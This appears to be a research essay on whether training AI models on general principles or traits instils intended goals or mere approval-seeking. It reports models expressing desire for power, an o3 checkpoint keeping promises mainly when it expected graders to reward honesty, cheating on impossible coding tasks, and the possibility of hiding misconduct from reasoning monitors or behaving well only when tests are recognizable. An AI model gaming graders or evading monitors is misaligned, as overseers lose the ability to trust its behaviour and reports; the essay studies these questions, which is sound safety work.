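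The general reward model's principles did not target the unwanted traits one by one, but it was only slightly worse at rejecting statements that expressed them. It was better at detecting ordinary harmful content than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Human raters found this assistant almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on more explicit rules about harm, and it expressed less desire for power. The ability to recognize many of the traits appeared only in larger models. More specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

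The general principle, *do what's best for humanity*, was closer to the tests than it sounds, because it summarised several rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) lists nine rules adapted from them, including one to put the good of humanity before one's own interests. A grader with that rule has a fairly direct reason to reject a stated desire for power. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses the same nine rules, along with the one-line version, as baselines for judging robot behaviour. Researchers therefore took up the idea, but this doesn't show that it works as well for robots.

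A general principle also leaves more to the model's interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a model will interpret "good for humanity" through its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others, and that developers would find this hard to detect before release. A model can also learn the wrong standard. Clymer and colleagues trained reward models to judge instruction following, but the models learned a standard from internet text that gave the same verdicts on most examples.

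Kundu and colleagues varied how a standard was stated, not the range of training tasks, so their experiment does not measure the effect of task breadth. It does suggest that a capable grader can apply one idea across many situations. But the tests mostly asked whether a model would agree with a statement, and the researchers stress that they measure what models say and do not assume that models have desires.

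### Would approval-seeking look the same?

Jagadeesh and colleagues see their results as evidence that trait training changes a model's general behaviour and doesn't just teach local heuristics. The transfer from health to coding supports this. But approval-seeking is also a general behaviour. A model could learn from health conversations that its graders reward honesty and caution, expect the same of graders elsewhere, and behave well on every test for that reason. The late o3 checkpoint, which usually kept its promise only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, shows how well such a model could appear to behave.

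Most of the evidence for transfer therefore doesn't show which of the two goals a model has learned. With either goal, we would expect the model to improve on the 53 outside tests and health training to improve its conduct in other subjects. The control with generic rewards doesn't settle the question, because an approval-seeking model would also learn different lessons from different graders. Resistance to harmful prompts doesn't settle it either, because a model that expects its grader to penalize dangerous medical advice has a reason to withhold such advice even when the prompt asks for it.

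Tests based on real use are more informative. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used privacy-protected data from real conversations, and the trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them. This makes it less likely that the model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a benchmark. But the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The model may behave better when a test is easier to recognize, or ordinary conversations may leave less room for improvement. Even a gain as large as on the other tests would not have ruled out approval-seeking. The training conversations were also meant to look realistic, so the model could have learned to expect grading in any conversation.

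The coding results are better evidence for the optimistic reading. On an impossible coding task, a model can pass the tests only by cheating, so a model that pursues the most visible score should cheat. Trait training reduced cheating, even when the training covered only health. But a model that expected someone to check its code for honesty would also cheat less. Training also made little difference in a separate evaluation with impossible coding tasks, where the rate of misconduct was 49.7% for the baseline and 47.3% for the model trained in 12 subjects.

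In that evaluation and two others, a second model read the model's written reasoning and looked for misconduct. The second model detected misconduct as well or better after trait training in all three, which counts against the model having learned to hide what it was doing. This doesn't show which goal the model learned, because an approval-seeking model that behaves well would have nothing to hide.

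To tell the goals apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes its grader wants. They could take the contrastive method that vigji applied to Olmo 3 and use it on the GPT-OSS-20B models that Samyani and Jozdien released. If trait training taught the intended goal, a model should stay honest even when it believes graders reward finishing the task by any means. If the training taught it to do what graders like, that belief should make it less honest. Running the same test on one model with trait training in health and another with trait training in many subjects would show whether the breadth of training changes the result.
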